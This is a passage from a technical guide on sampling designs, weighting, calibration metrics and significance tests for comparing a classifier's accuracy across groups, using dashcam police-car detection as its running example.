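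Training images can also leak into the test even when no image is in both sets. A dashcam may photograph the same parked police car several times within a few seconds. Franchi and colleagues removed images with identical coordinates and timestamps, but frames taken a second apart would pass that filter. Suppose a researcher labels every frame from 50 taxi trips and sets aside a random fifth of the frames for testing. The classifier finds 95% of the police cars that also appear in a training frame, but only 75% of the others. If 60% of the police cars in the test frames also appear in training frames, the measured recall is 0.87. In millions of photographs from other trips, hardly any of the police cars appear in a training frame, so recall there is about 0.75.

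Researchers who make maps from satellite images face the same problem. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (Sialelli, Young and colleagues, 2026) warns against using the standard tiles of satellite imagery to split data into training and test sets, because the tiles overlap and the same ground can end up in both sets. When the training and test data come from the same clusters, such as a set of field surveys, *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation* (Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues, 2025) advises using each cluster for either training or testing, but not both. For dashcam images, this means splitting by trip or location instead of by frame.

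Splitting by trip stops the leak, but the test frames still represent only those 50 trips. A random sample from the whole collection avoids both problems. Some of its images may show streets that also appear in training images, but this doesn't distort the result, because about the same share of the whole collection does too. Tyukavina and colleagues explain that excluding places near the training sites would make the results valid only for the places that remain.

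### Why random selection gives unbiased rates

An estimate is unbiased if its average over all the samples the researcher could have drawn equals the true value. Suppose a group has F flagged images and T of them contain a police car, so precision is T/F. The researcher draws a simple random sample from the group, so every set of images of the chosen size is equally likely. If the sample includes k flagged images, they are equally likely to be any k of the F, so each contains a police car with probability T/F. On average, k × T/F of them contain one, and dividing by k gives T/F, the true precision.

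The same argument works for the false omission rate using unflagged images, for recall using images that contain a police car, and for the false positive rate using images that don't. It requires no assumption about the photographs, which may resemble each other or come from neighboring streets, because the randomness comes from how the sample is drawn. In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) stress that, for maps too, similarity between nearby places doesn't bias an estimate from a random sample.

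An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth in any one sample. If 2% of images contain a police car, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 20 such images. With a true recall of 0.80, the measured recall could easily be 0.65 or 0.95. The likely size of the error depends on the number of labeled images, so a sample of 1,000 is about as informative for a collection of 25 million photographs as for one of 100,000. Tyukavina and colleagues call it a common misconception that the error depends on the share of the collection that is labeled.

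### Test sets with extra positives

When the object is rare, annotators labeling a random sample spend most of their time on images that don't contain it. Researchers therefore often add images that are likely to contain the object. Franchi and colleagues did this for their training set, choosing images taken near police stations to raise the share with police cars from about 1% to 7%, but they kept their test set random.

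The next table shows what would happen if a researcher enriched the test set this way. Recall is 0.80 and the false positive rate is 0.2% in both columns, and the counts are per 100,000 images.

| | Random test set | Enriched test set |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a police car | 1,000 | 7,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 800 | 5,600 |
| False alarms | 198 | 186 |
| Missed | 200 | 1,400 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.97 |
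| False omission rate | 0.20% | 1.49% |

Enrichment makes the same classifier's precision look much better and its false omission rate look much worse. If the researcher uses the enriched values in the predictive-value correction for two groups with true prevalences of 1% and 2%, the estimates are 2.4% and 3.2%, and the estimated ratio is 1.31 instead of 2. The same correction gave a ratio of 1.59 with pooled values from a random sample.

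Enrichment can also make a calibration check pass when it should fail. In the same two groups, the true precision is 0.80 and 0.89. If the researcher enriches both groups' test images to 7% positives, the measured precision will be 0.97 in both.

Recall is safer because it is measured only on images that contain the object, so adding more of them doesn't bias it if they are typical. But police cars near a station may be parked in rows and easy to see, while those elsewhere may be moving or half hidden. The false positive rate likewise depends on whether the images without police cars are typical.

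Adding images that the classifier has flagged is especially misleading. Suppose a test set has 100 random images with police cars from each group, and recall is 0.80 in group A and 0.60 in group B. The researcher then searches the flagged images and adds 300 more images with police cars for each group. The classifier has found all of the added images by definition, so measured recall rises to 0.95 (380/400) in group A and 0.90 (360/400) in group B, and the difference between the groups shrinks from 20 percentage points to 5.

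### Oversampling with known probabilities

A researcher can label more of the useful images and still avoid these errors by controlling and recording each image's chance of selection. In a probability sample, every image in the population has some chance of selection, and the researcher knows that chance for each image selected. Simple random sampling is the most basic way to draw one. In stratified sampling, the researcher divides the images into strata, such as flagged and unflagged, and draws a random sample from each.

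Inverse-probability weighting gives each image a weight of one divided by its chance of selection, so images from a heavily sampled stratum count for less in the total. An image with a 1 in 20 chance of selection represents 20 images and has a weight of 20. The next table applies these weights to the group from the first section, which has 1,600 police cars in flagged images and 400 in unflagged ones. The sample counts are expected values.

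| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Images in the group | 1,796 | 98,204 |
| Chance of selection | 1 in 4 | 1 in 20 |
| Images labeled | 449 | 4,910 |
| Labeled images with a police car | 400 | 20 |
| Weight | 4 | 20 |
| Weighted number of police cars | 1,600 | 400 |

Precision is 400/449, or 0.89, and the false omission rate is 20/4,910, or 0.41%. Both are correct without weights because the researcher sampled at random within each row of classifier output. Recall and the false positive rate need weights to be correct. Recall is 400/420, or 0.95, in the raw counts but 1,600/2,000, or 0.80, after weighting. The false positive rate is about 1% in the raw counts but 0.2% after weighting.

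A simple random sample with the same number of labels would include about 96 flagged images instead of 449, so its estimate of precision would have about twice the standard error. Stratifying barely improves the estimate of recall, which still depends on the 20 missed police cars in the sample, each with a weight of 20. The sample could easily have included 15 or 25 of them by chance.

The quantities a researcher can read directly from the labels depend on the design.

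| How the researcher selects images | Correct without weights | What needs more work |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | Prevalence, predictive values and error rates | Nothing |
| Random within each group | The same quantities for each group | Values for all groups together need weights |
| Random within flagged and unflagged images | Predictive values | Prevalence and error rates need weights |
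| Random within score ranges | Share of images with the object in each range | Prevalence, error rates and overall predictive values need weights |
| Random within images with and without the object | Error rates | Predictive values need a separate estimate of prevalence |

Sampling within groups is useful when one group is small. If only 5% of the photographs come from group B, a simple random sample of 2,000 would include about 100 from that group. The researcher can instead draw 1,000 from each group and compare their precision. The last design in the table is common in research on prevalence estimation, but Wu and Resnick point out that it is unrealistic for large collections because the researcher would need to know the labels before drawing the sample.

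In their simulations, Wu and Resnick drew up to 200 items from each of ten score ranges. They warn against calculating the score distributions for positive and negative items directly from such a sample. The researcher should first estimate the calibration curve, then combine it with the scores of the whole dataset. Like weighting, this restores each score to its true share.

Labeling different numbers of images from each score range can give a more precise estimate than labeling equal numbers. Tyukavina and colleagues give a formula, known as Neyman allocation, for minimizing the standard error of an estimated share. It allocates labels to each score range in proportion to the range's size multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of images in the range that contain the object. The table applies the formula to group A's scores from the first section, with 1,000 labels.

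| Score range | Images in group A | Simple random sample | Equal numbers | Neyman allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 97,604 | 976 | 200 | 868 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 600 | 6 | 200 | 46 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 2 | 200 | 17 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 3 | 200 | 20 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 1,296 | 13 | 200 | 49 |
| Standard error of prevalence, in percentage points | | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Neyman allocation still assigns most of the labels to the lowest-scoring images. Only 0.26% of these images contain a police car, but there are so many of them that they account for most of the uncertainty. The formula requires a rough value of p for each stratum, which Tyukavina and colleagues suggest getting from a pilot sample of, say, 50 items per stratum. But a pilot sample of 50 low-scoring images has an 88% chance of including no police car, in which case the formula would allocate no labels to the stratum that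 should get the most.

These designs can greatly reduce the labeling needed. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (Kumar and Raj, 2016) found that stratified sampling reduced the variance of accuracy estimates by over 65% in several cases compared with simple random sampling. When positives are very rare, giving each item its own selection probability can improve estimates further. In experiments on two datasets with 5,000 labels, *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) found that this method reduced the mean squared error of estimated precision and recall by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with both simple random and ordinary stratified sampling.

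The same approach works for false positives. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) notes that a random subset of negative items may contain no false positives, which would give an estimate of zero. The researchers therefore sampled likely false positives more heavily and weighted the results. In street photographs, likely false positives might be images of white SUVs or taxis. The sample must still include some images that don't seem likely to be errors, because weighting can't account for images that had no chance of selection.

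### The standard in satellite mapping

Satellite mapping has had rules for this kind of sampling for years. A classifier makes a land-cover map by sorting each piece of ground into categories such as forest or cropland, and governments use these maps to estimate how much forest a country has lost. Pixel counting, which means adding up the mapped area, is the same as classify and count, so it has the same bias. Olofsson, Foody and colleagues (2014), in *Good practices for estimating area and assessing accuracy of land change*, recommend estimating areas from the labels of sampled locations and reporting confidence intervals.

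In their protocol for an international committee of space agencies, Tyukavina and colleagues make a probability sample the standard for estimating both accuracy and area. They recommend spending at least 30% of a mapping project's budget on checking accuracy, and describe an unchecked map as "just a prototype or an untested hypothesis". They also warn that a map validated only globally may be unreliable for a single country, because accuracy varies between places. Researchers comparing neighborhoods have the same reason to check each group separately.

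Mapmakers may use the map to choose the strata. Tyukavina and colleagues explain that this doesn't bias the result, because the strata affect only its precision. For rare changes such as deforestation, they suggest a separate stratum around the mapped areas, since missed cases tend to lie near their edges. A rough equivalent for street photographs would be a stratum of images that score just below the threshold.

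Sialelli and colleagues warn that an ordinary held-out test set usually isn't a probability sample of the map, so a good test result doesn't establish that the map is accurate. They contrast two projects. WorldCereal tested its global cropland map at 50,000 randomly selected sites, which were chosen before the maps existed and labeled by several experts. Crop types were harder to check from above, so the team compared them with whatever street-level photographs were available and called the result agreement instead of accuracy. The other project tested a map of tree heights against held-out laser measurements from an instrument that collects no data north of 51.6° N, so the test doesn't measure the map's accuracy for the forests it covers beyond that line.

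### The dispute over spatial cross-validation

Many ecologists have no random sample, only measurements from places that someone happened to visit. They usually test their models by cross-validation. They might split the data into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. Researchers disagree about whether to split the data at random or keep measurements from the same area together, a method called spatial cross-validation.

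Supporters of spatial cross-validation argue that a random split makes the test too easy because nearby places resemble each other, much like near-duplicate frames. *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* used data on 11.8 million trees in central Africa to predict forest biomass. The model seemed to explain more than half of the variation when tested with a random split, but explained almost none with spatial splits. Roberts et al. (2017) also favor splitting data into blocks, but caution that this can overstate a model's errors by testing it on conditions missing from its training data.

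Wadoux and colleagues reject spatial cross-validation for measuring map accuracy. They treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon as the truth, repeatedly drew 500 locations to train a model, and compared the estimated error with the true error across the whole map. A separate random sample gave unbiased estimates. Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the training locations were spread across the region, but underestimated the error when they were clustered. Spatial cross-validation overestimated the error in every case, because it tested the model only on places far from its training locations, while much of the map is close to them.

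By contrast, *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023) found in its simulations that spatial methods gave better estimates overall than random splits. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, reran the Amazon experiment with more kinds of training data. To explain the differing results, they suggest that a random split suits training data spread across the mapped area, while a spatial split suits predictions for a new region, and that most real cases lie in between. They recommend a split that puts test points about as far from the training points as the mapped locations are. This worked well in their simulation except when the model had to predict for a new region, where the estimates were still too optimistic.

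Both sides agree that a random sample of the mapped area is better than any form of cross-validation. A researcher who already has all the photographs can draw one without settling the dispute. The random sample matters more when the labels come from one city and the photographs from another. Even a careful split of New York images may give the wrong error rates for Chicago, so the researcher needs labels from Chicago too.

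### Streets that the cameras missed

A random sample of the collected images represents only those images. Franchi and colleagues used dashcam photographs from rideshare drivers, whose routes depend on where their passengers want to go. The first batch, of about 4 million images, had none from Queens, the Bronx or Staten Island and too many from Thursday nights. The researchers therefore based their main comparison on a later batch of about 21 million, which covered 99.6% of the city's census block groups.

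Even with images from nearly every area, the streets and times within an area can be unrepresentative. Franchi and colleagues note that protests bring many police cars but may also close streets to traffic, so dashcams miss both the protests and the police cars. They reduced this problem by using images from October 2020 onward, when there were fewer protests, but could not rule out similar problems. Tyukavina and colleagues note that a survey taken along roads has no chance of selecting places away from them. Weighting can correct for streets that the cameras visited too rarely, if the researcher knows how underrepresented those streets are, but not for streets the cameras never visited.

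Such gaps can change a measured disparity without affecting the calibration check, and Pfohl and colleagues warn that selection bias can invalidate comparisons between groups. Suppose police cars are visible in 2% of possible street views in group A's neighborhoods. In group B's neighborhoods, 95% of possible views are on open streets, where police cars are also visible 2% of the time, and 5% are on closed streets, where they are visible 40% of the time. The true prevalence in group B is then 3.9%, nearly twice group A's. If dashcams can't enter the closed streets, the estimate would be 2% for both groups even with a perfect classifier. Labeling more dashcam images would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it.

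## Statistical tests for differences between groups

Even if a classifier performs equally well in two groups, its measured precision will rarely be exactly the same in both, because each measurement uses a limited number of labeled images. A statistical test estimates the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. Researchers usually call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well.

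### Testing yes/no outputs

Precision, the false omission rate, recall and the false positive rate are all proportions, so the same test works for each. Only the set of images changes. For example, precision is calculated over flagged images, and recall over images that contain the object.

The two-proportion z-test divides the difference between the two shares by its standard error:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

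Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares in the two groups, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of images, and p is the share in both groups combined. The difference is significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

Suppose the labeled sample has 100 images with police cars from each group, and the classifier flags 80 of them in group A and 60 in group B. The combined share is 0.70, so the standard error is √(0.70 × 0.30 × 0.02), or 0.065. Dividing the difference of 0.20 by this gives a z of 3.1 and a p-value of 0.002. For the confidence interval, the researcher uses each group's own share:

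0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20/100 + 0.60 × 0.40/100) = 0.20 ± 0.12

The true difference in recall is therefore probably between 0.08 and 0.32. The interval is more useful than the p-value because the researcher can calculate how much the measured disparity would change at each end. If 2% of images contain a police car, a recall gap of 0.08 changes the flagged rate by 0.16 percentage points, and a gap of 0.32 changes it by 0.64.

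If the researcher labeled a larger share of flagged than unflagged images, the standard errors for recall and the false positive rate must also account for the sampling weights.

The z-test also relies on an approximation that fails when counts are very small, as they often are for the false omission rate of a rare object. Suppose annotators check 1,000 unflagged images from each group and find no missed police cars in group A and five in group B. The z-test gives a p-value of 0.025, which looks significant. Fisher's exact test instead calculates the probability directly. If the groups had the same false omission rate, each of the five cars would be about equally likely to be in either group, and all five would be in the same group about one time in 16, which gives a p-value of 0.06. A common rule is to use an exact test when any expected count is below five, and here only 2.5 missed cars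 are expected in each group.

Confidence intervals for a single rate have the same problem. The simplest formula gives group A's false omission rate an interval of zero to zero, even though 1,000 images cannot rule out missed police cars. The Wilson interval runs from zero to 0.38%. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) uses the Wilson interval for the accuracy of a chest X-ray classifier.

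### Bootstrapping clustered images

Suppose the 100 images with police cars in each group show 20 different parked cars, each photographed five times. If the classifier finds each car in all five photographs or in none, each group has only 20 independent results. The confidence interval for the difference in recall then widens from [0.08, 0.32] to [−0.08, 0.48], which includes zero.

A researcher who draws individual images at random from the whole collection can still use the ordinary formulas to describe that collection. The analysis needs to account for clusters when the researcher samples whole trips, streets or days, or wants the result to hold for photographs taken later by other cars.

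The cluster bootstrap accounts for correlation between images in the same cluster by resampling clusters instead of images. If the sample contains 80 streets, the researcher draws 80 streets at random with replacement. The researcher keeps every labeled image from each drawn street, recalculates recall in both groups, and records the difference. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded differences is a 95% confidence interval. If one car drove through both groups' neighborhoods, the researcher should resample whole trips, so that a rainy day or a dirty lens affects both groups in the same repetition.

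Biswas (2026) used this approach in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* to compare demographic groups in a test of a deepfake detector. The data had thousands of video frames but only 70 people, so Biswas resampled people. Resampling frames would have made the results look far more certain than they were.

The method needs a reasonable number of clusters, and none should dominate. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) test hospital data only when each group has patients from at least 15 hospitals and no hospital supplies more than 20% of the group's patients. They also require an effective number of at least 10 hospitals, which they calculate by squaring the total number of patients and dividing by the sum of the squared numbers from each hospital. By the same formula, if 60 of 100 street images come from one trip and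 five come from each of eight others, the nine trips count as only 2.6.

### A regression test for scores

For scores, the question is whether the same score means the same chance of the object in both groups. A logistic regression can test this:

log-odds of the object = a + b × score + c × group + d × score × group

The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0.5. The score also enters the regression as log-odds, and "group" is 0 for group A and 1 for group B.

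| Coefficient | What it describes | Value if the score is calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| a | Log-odds of the object in group A at a score of 0.5 | 0, if group A's scores are accurate probabilities |
| b | How quickly the log-odds rise with the score in group A | 1, if group A's scores are accurate probabilities |
| c | Difference between the groups at a score of 0.5 | 0, if calibrated across groups |
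| d | Difference between the groups' slopes | 0, if calibrated across groups |

Calibration across groups requires both c and d to be zero, so the researcher should test them together. The usual choice is a likelihood-ratio test, which measures how much worse the regression fits without them. Testing c alone would miss two calibration curves that cross at 0.5 and differ everywhere else.

In the first section's calibration table, group A's scores were accurate but group B's were too low for many images. Fitting the regression to that table gives a c of about 0.25 and a d of about −0.09. At a score of 0.5, the fitted chance of a police car is 50% in group A and 56% in group B. But the regression fits only a straight line for each group. For group B images scored 0.25, it predicts a 32% chance of a police car, but 40% of them contain one. Researchers should therefore also look at the calibration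 curves, or add curved terms to the regression.

The same regression works for yes/no outputs if the researcher replaces the score with 1 for flagged images and 0 for the rest. The coefficient c is then the difference between the groups' false omission rates, and c + d is the difference in their precision. The standard errors still need to account for any clustering of the images.

A researcher who plans to add up scores can run a simpler test. Modenesi and colleagues average the score minus the true label in each group, then test whether the two averages differ. In the calibration table, this average is close to zero in group A and −0.0035 in group B, which is why the estimate from group B's scores was too low. If scores are too high in one range and too low in another, the errors can cancel in this average, but they also cancel in the researcher's sum.

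### Summary measures that mislead

Computer scientists often describe a classifier's performance with a single number that doesn't depend on a threshold. Average precision, for example, is the mean of the precision at each threshold where recall increases. Like precision, it is higher in the group where the object is more common, even if the classifier's error rates are the same in both groups.

Hall, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers*, measured how performance gaps between groups change when an object is equally common in each group's images. They tested CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, on photographs that annotators had described with words for men or for women. At first, CLIP seemed to recognize umbrellas, dresses and hair better in the photographs of women. When Hall and colleagues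 resampled the photographs so that each group had one image with the object for every five without it, these gaps shrank or disappeared, and the gaps for earrings and helmets reversed. Average precision over all objects had shown no significant gap between the groups, but after resampling it showed better performance for men.

They found similar effects when they compared two other models on household photographs from different continents. With a fixed ratio, the gaps between continents shrank for many objects, and for bookcases the other model now had the larger gap. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) proves that choosing models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision approximates, favors the group with the higher prevalence when prevalence differs enough between groups.

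The choice of which images to include also changed the results. Annotators had often labeled pairs of animals "mother" and "child", so some animal pictures counted as photographs of women. Removing these pictures reduced the gap for bears.

Hall and colleagues recommend either comparing recall and false positive rates or giving every group the same ratio of positive to negative images. This is good advice for judging whether a classifier recognizes objects equally well across groups, but equalizing the ratio would invalidate a test of predictive values because, like using an enriched test set, it can make precision look equal when it isn't.

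The AUC doesn't depend on prevalence, but it can't reveal miscalibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) gives an example using predictions of hospital deaths from APACHE IV, a severity score for intensive-care patients. The AUC was noticeably higher for African American patients than for white patients, but the score was badly miscalibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for white patients.

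### Expected calibration error and its bias

The most common summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher bins the images by score, as for a calibration curve, and averages the gaps between the two values in each bin, ignoring their signs and weighting each bin by its number of images:

ECE = Σ (images in bin / all images) × |share with the object − average score|

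For group B in the calibration table, the ECE is only about 0.004, even though the scores miss more than a sixth of the images that contain a police car. Police cars appear in just 2% of the images. When an object is this rare, almost all scores are near zero, so the ECE can be tiny even when the prevalence estimate is badly wrong.

Because ECE ignores the sign of calibration errors, two groups can have the same ECE even when their scores are wrong in opposite directions. Suppose all scores are 5 percentage points too high in group A and 5 points too low in group B. The ECE is 0.05 in both groups, but adding up the scores to estimate prevalence misstates the difference between the groups by 10 points.

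Taking the absolute value of each bin's gap also makes the ECE too high in small samples. If a bin's scores are accurate, the measured gap will be slightly positive in some samples and slightly negative in others, and these errors average out to zero. Without their signs, they all count as miscalibration. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call this "folding bias". The bias is largest when the true error is small compared with the noise. In their illustration, a true error of 0.010 appears as 0.025 on average, while one of 0.045 appears as 0.047.

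If the true error is zero, the average measured gap is about 0.8 times the standard error. For example, in a bin where the average score is 0.5 and half of the images contain the object, the average measured gap is 0.009 with 2,000 images and 0.040 with 100. The smaller group would therefore appear more than four times as badly calibrated, even though the scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups.

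*Towards Unraveling Calibration Biases in Medical Image Analysis* (Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues, 2023) examined a skin cancer classifier. The data included 1,494 photographs with a recorded skin tone, with about 20 light-skinned cases for every dark-skinned one. The AUC and similar measures did not differ significantly between the groups, but several calibration measures, including the ECE, seemed worse for dark-skinned patients. These differences disappeared when the researchers randomly reduced the light-skinned group to the size of the dark-skinned one.

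That alone doesn't prove the gaps were false, because a smaller sample also makes real differences harder to detect. Ricci Lara and colleagues therefore simulated a million cases with known true probabilities. Even with perfectly calibrated scores, the ECE was higher on 10% of the test data than on all of it. The effect faded as they made the scores less accurate. Recalibrating a model before comparing groups therefore makes the comparison more vulnerable to this sample-size bias.

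*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) reduces this bias by estimating the part of the ECE that comes from noise and subtracting it. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) recommends such corrected versions for hypothesis tests, because tests using the ordinary ECE reject well-calibrated models too often. Sadatsafavi and colleagues instead look for the true errors that, with noise added, would produce the measured ones on average. In simulations, the version of their method that removed the most bias could make estimates slightly less accurate when there was little bias to remove.

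The choice of bins also affects the result. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that estimates of calibration error were less biased when bins held equal numbers of images than when they had equal widths. In an audit of models that predict diseases, *KAISEN* (2026) calculated the ECE with both types of bins for 1,248 combinations of group and model. The average was 0.076 with equal numbers and 0.069 with equal widths, and the two methods ranked the combinations similarly. The error in the worst bin averaged 0.341, so a model can have a modest ECE and still be badly calibrated over some range of scores.

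### Significant gaps that came from a software fault

Bins with equal numbers of images can give misleading results when many images have the same score. An early version of Biswas's deepfake study reported significant differences in calibration by gender, age and skin appearance. Biswas later traced these differences to how the software handled tied scores.

The software sorted the images by score before binning them and left tied images in their original order. The data listed all the real images before the fakes, so tied images went into bins that were entirely real or entirely fake. In one case, the detector's recalibrated score was 0.838 for every image, and 83.0% of the images were fake. The correct ECE was 0.008, but the software reported 0.268 because it compared 0.838 with a share of fakes that was 0 in the real bins and 1 in the fake bins.

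After Biswas broke the ties at random, the measured error in each demographic group fell by a factor of two to four. The gender gap changed sign, and the confidence interval for every gap between groups included zero. The data included only 70 people, so moderate gaps could have gone undetected.

Street-image researchers could easily run into the same fault, because a vision-language model that reports its confidence may give thousands of images a score of exactly 0.9, and a dataset may list all the positive images first. Biswas suggests a simple check of the software. If every image has the same score, the ECE should equal the difference between that score and the share of images with the object.

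### The Kuiper metric and multicalibration

Scores are multicalibrated if they are calibrated within each of many groups, including overlapping ones such as low-income neighborhoods and neighborhoods photographed at night. *Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure multicalibration without bins.

Their method sorts a group's images by score and keeps a running total of the true label (1 or 0) minus the score. If the scores are calibrated, the total wanders randomly around zero. If they are too low over some range, the total climbs steadily there. The difference between the highest and lowest points of the running total equals the largest total error over any continuous range of scores. The Kuiper metric is this difference divided by the number of images.

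For group B in the calibration table, the total rises by about 370 across all scores below 0.5, because that many more images contain a police car than the scores imply. Dividing by 100,000 gives a Kuiper metric of 0.0037.

To judge whether such a value is large, Guy and colleagues compare it with the noise expected if the scores were perfectly calibrated:

noise = √[Σ score × (1 − score)] / number of images

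If all of group B's images were labeled, the noise would be about 0.00023, and the Kuiper metric would be 16 times the noise. Chance alone would give a ratio of about 1.6 on average. When there are many groups, Guy and colleagues divide each group's Kuiper metric by its noise, take the largest ratio, and multiply it by the noise for the whole population to return it to the original scale. They report the result.

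A test of the normalized metric used census data from 134,094 California households and a model that predicted whether a household had a tablet computer. An algorithm generated the groups by repeatedly splitting the households on randomly chosen characteristics. Recalibrating the model reduced the normalized metric from 0.057 to 0.017. Without division by noise, the largest Kuiper metric rose from 0.41 to 0.53 even though calibration had improved, because the maximum came from tiny groups whose values were mostly noise.

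Guy and colleagues acknowledge that dividing by noise may make a small group with serious miscalibration count for less than a large group with mild miscalibration. A researcher comparing two neighborhoods of very different size should therefore report each group's Kuiper metric as well as the maximum. Like the ECE, the metric measures whether scores are accurate probabilities, so scores can do badly on it in every group and still be calibrated across groups.

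### Many groups and many tests

If a researcher compares each of ten groups with the remaining images, once on precision and once on the false omission rate, that makes 20 tests. If neither measure differs between groups and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one test will be significant at the 0.05 level.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.0025. The difference in recall in the first example, with a p-value of 0.002, would still be just significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/20, the second with 2 × 0.05/20, and so on. The researcher finds the largest p-value below its limit and treats it and all smaller ones as significant. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5%,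 instead of limiting the chance of any false alarm.

The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when groups overlap, because their results are usually correlated. Modenesi and colleagues use the bootstrap to estimate how large the biggest deviation across all groups would be by chance, and use that estimate to set the width of every confidence interval. All of these corrections make real differences harder to detect, so a researcher who hopes to show that a classifier is calibrated has an incentive to test many groups and correct heavily.

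Combining characteristics, such as income, race and time of day, soon produces groups with very few images. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) chooses the test based on group size. It compares the share of positive outputs in a group with the share among everyone else. If each side has at least 30 positive and 30 negative outputs, it uses a test much like the z-test. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian method. This method starts by treating all possible rates as equally plausible, uses the counts to update how plausible each rate is, and then draws many possible values for the difference between the two rates. The middle 95% of these values forms the interval.

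In a dataset for predicting income, one of Ferrara and colleagues' groups had only two people. The ordinary formula and the bootstrap both gave an interval from −0.204 to −0.192, which looks precise. But both methods estimate variation from the data, and these two people had the same output, so there was no variation within the group. The Bayesian interval ran from −0.19 to 0.49. Ferrara and colleagues also apply their method to recall, where the intervals are wider because recall is calculated from only the positive cases.

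### Searching for groups nobody named

A classifier may fail on groups that the researcher didn't think to test. It might detect police cars equally well in rich and poor neighborhoods overall but miss most of them at night or through a wet windshield. Several methods search for such groups automatically.

Bissoto and colleagues tested a classifier that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. They sorted the images into 15 clusters, using the classifier's outputs and a description of each image from a general-purpose vision model. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the clusters, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by recorded characteristics such as age, sex and race. Some clusters had an obvious theme. Many images in one of the least accurate clusters contained pacemakers, and other clusters differed in the angle of the X-ray.

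Part of the difference comes from the method, though, because the classifier's outputs helped define the clusters. Some clusters therefore consist mainly of images with high scores. Such a cluster will have high recall and many false positives even if the classifier has no particular weakness there. In the cluster with the lowest accuracy, for example, recall and the false positive rate were both 0.98, which means the classifier flagged nearly every image.

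Modenesi and colleagues avoid this by grouping cases without using the classifier's outputs or errors. They train a separate model, a random forest, to predict the true outcome, and group cases that the forest treats as similar. However, the search can miss errors linked to something that doesn't help predict the outcome. For instance, a smudged lens may stop the classifier from detecting a police car, but the smudge doesn't help predict whether one is present.

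Both teams define the groups on one set of data and test them on another. Searching and testing on the same images would almost guarantee a significant result, because the search picks out groups where the classifier happened to do badly. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a different test, which looks for miscalibration among all the subgroups in the audit data at once, without a list of them in advance.

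A hidden group matters for measuring a disparity if it is more common in one of the compared groups than in the other, or if the classifier performs differently on it in each. Modenesi and colleagues separate these two cases using artificial data based on a health-care algorithm. They found that the algorithm underestimated illness in the sickest patients. Black patients were overrepresented in that cluster, but the size of the error also differed between Black and white patients within it. In street images, group B's recall might be low because more of its photographs were taken at night, when the classifier performs poorly for both groups, or because the classifier performs worse on group B even among night photographs. In the first case, a researcher can measure recall separately for day and night and apply the same two values to both groups. In the second, the researcher needs separate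 day and night values for each group.

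## What a finding of no significant difference shows

When a test finds no significant difference in a classifier's precision, it is a mistake to conclude that the precision is equal across groups. *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) reports that around half of scientific papers make this kind of mistake. A p-value is calculated on the assumption that the groups are equal, so it can't measure how likely that assumption is. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that a result can be non-significant either because there is no meaningful difference or because the sample was too small or too variable to detect one.

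Suppose true precision is 0.825 in one group and 0.775 in the other, and annotators label 200 flagged images from each. The two-proportion test from the previous section will give a non-significant result 76% of the time. If precision were equal, it would do so 95% of the time. A researcher who gets a non-significant result has therefore learned very little about whether precision is equal or differs by this much.

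### Power and the smallest detectable difference

The power of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when the true gap is a given size. In the example, the power to detect a 5-point gap is only 24%. The smallest detectable difference is the smallest true gap the test would detect with a chosen power, usually 80%.

Both depend on the standard error. With 200 flagged images per group and precision near 0.80, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.80 × 0.20/200), or 4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is therefore about 8 points wide on each side. A measured difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant, and the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger for this to happen 80% of the time. That gives:

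smallest detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × 4 points ≈ 11 points

| True gap in precision | Power with 200 flagged images per group | Power with 1,000 flagged images per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 8% | 20% |
| 5 points | 24% | 80% |
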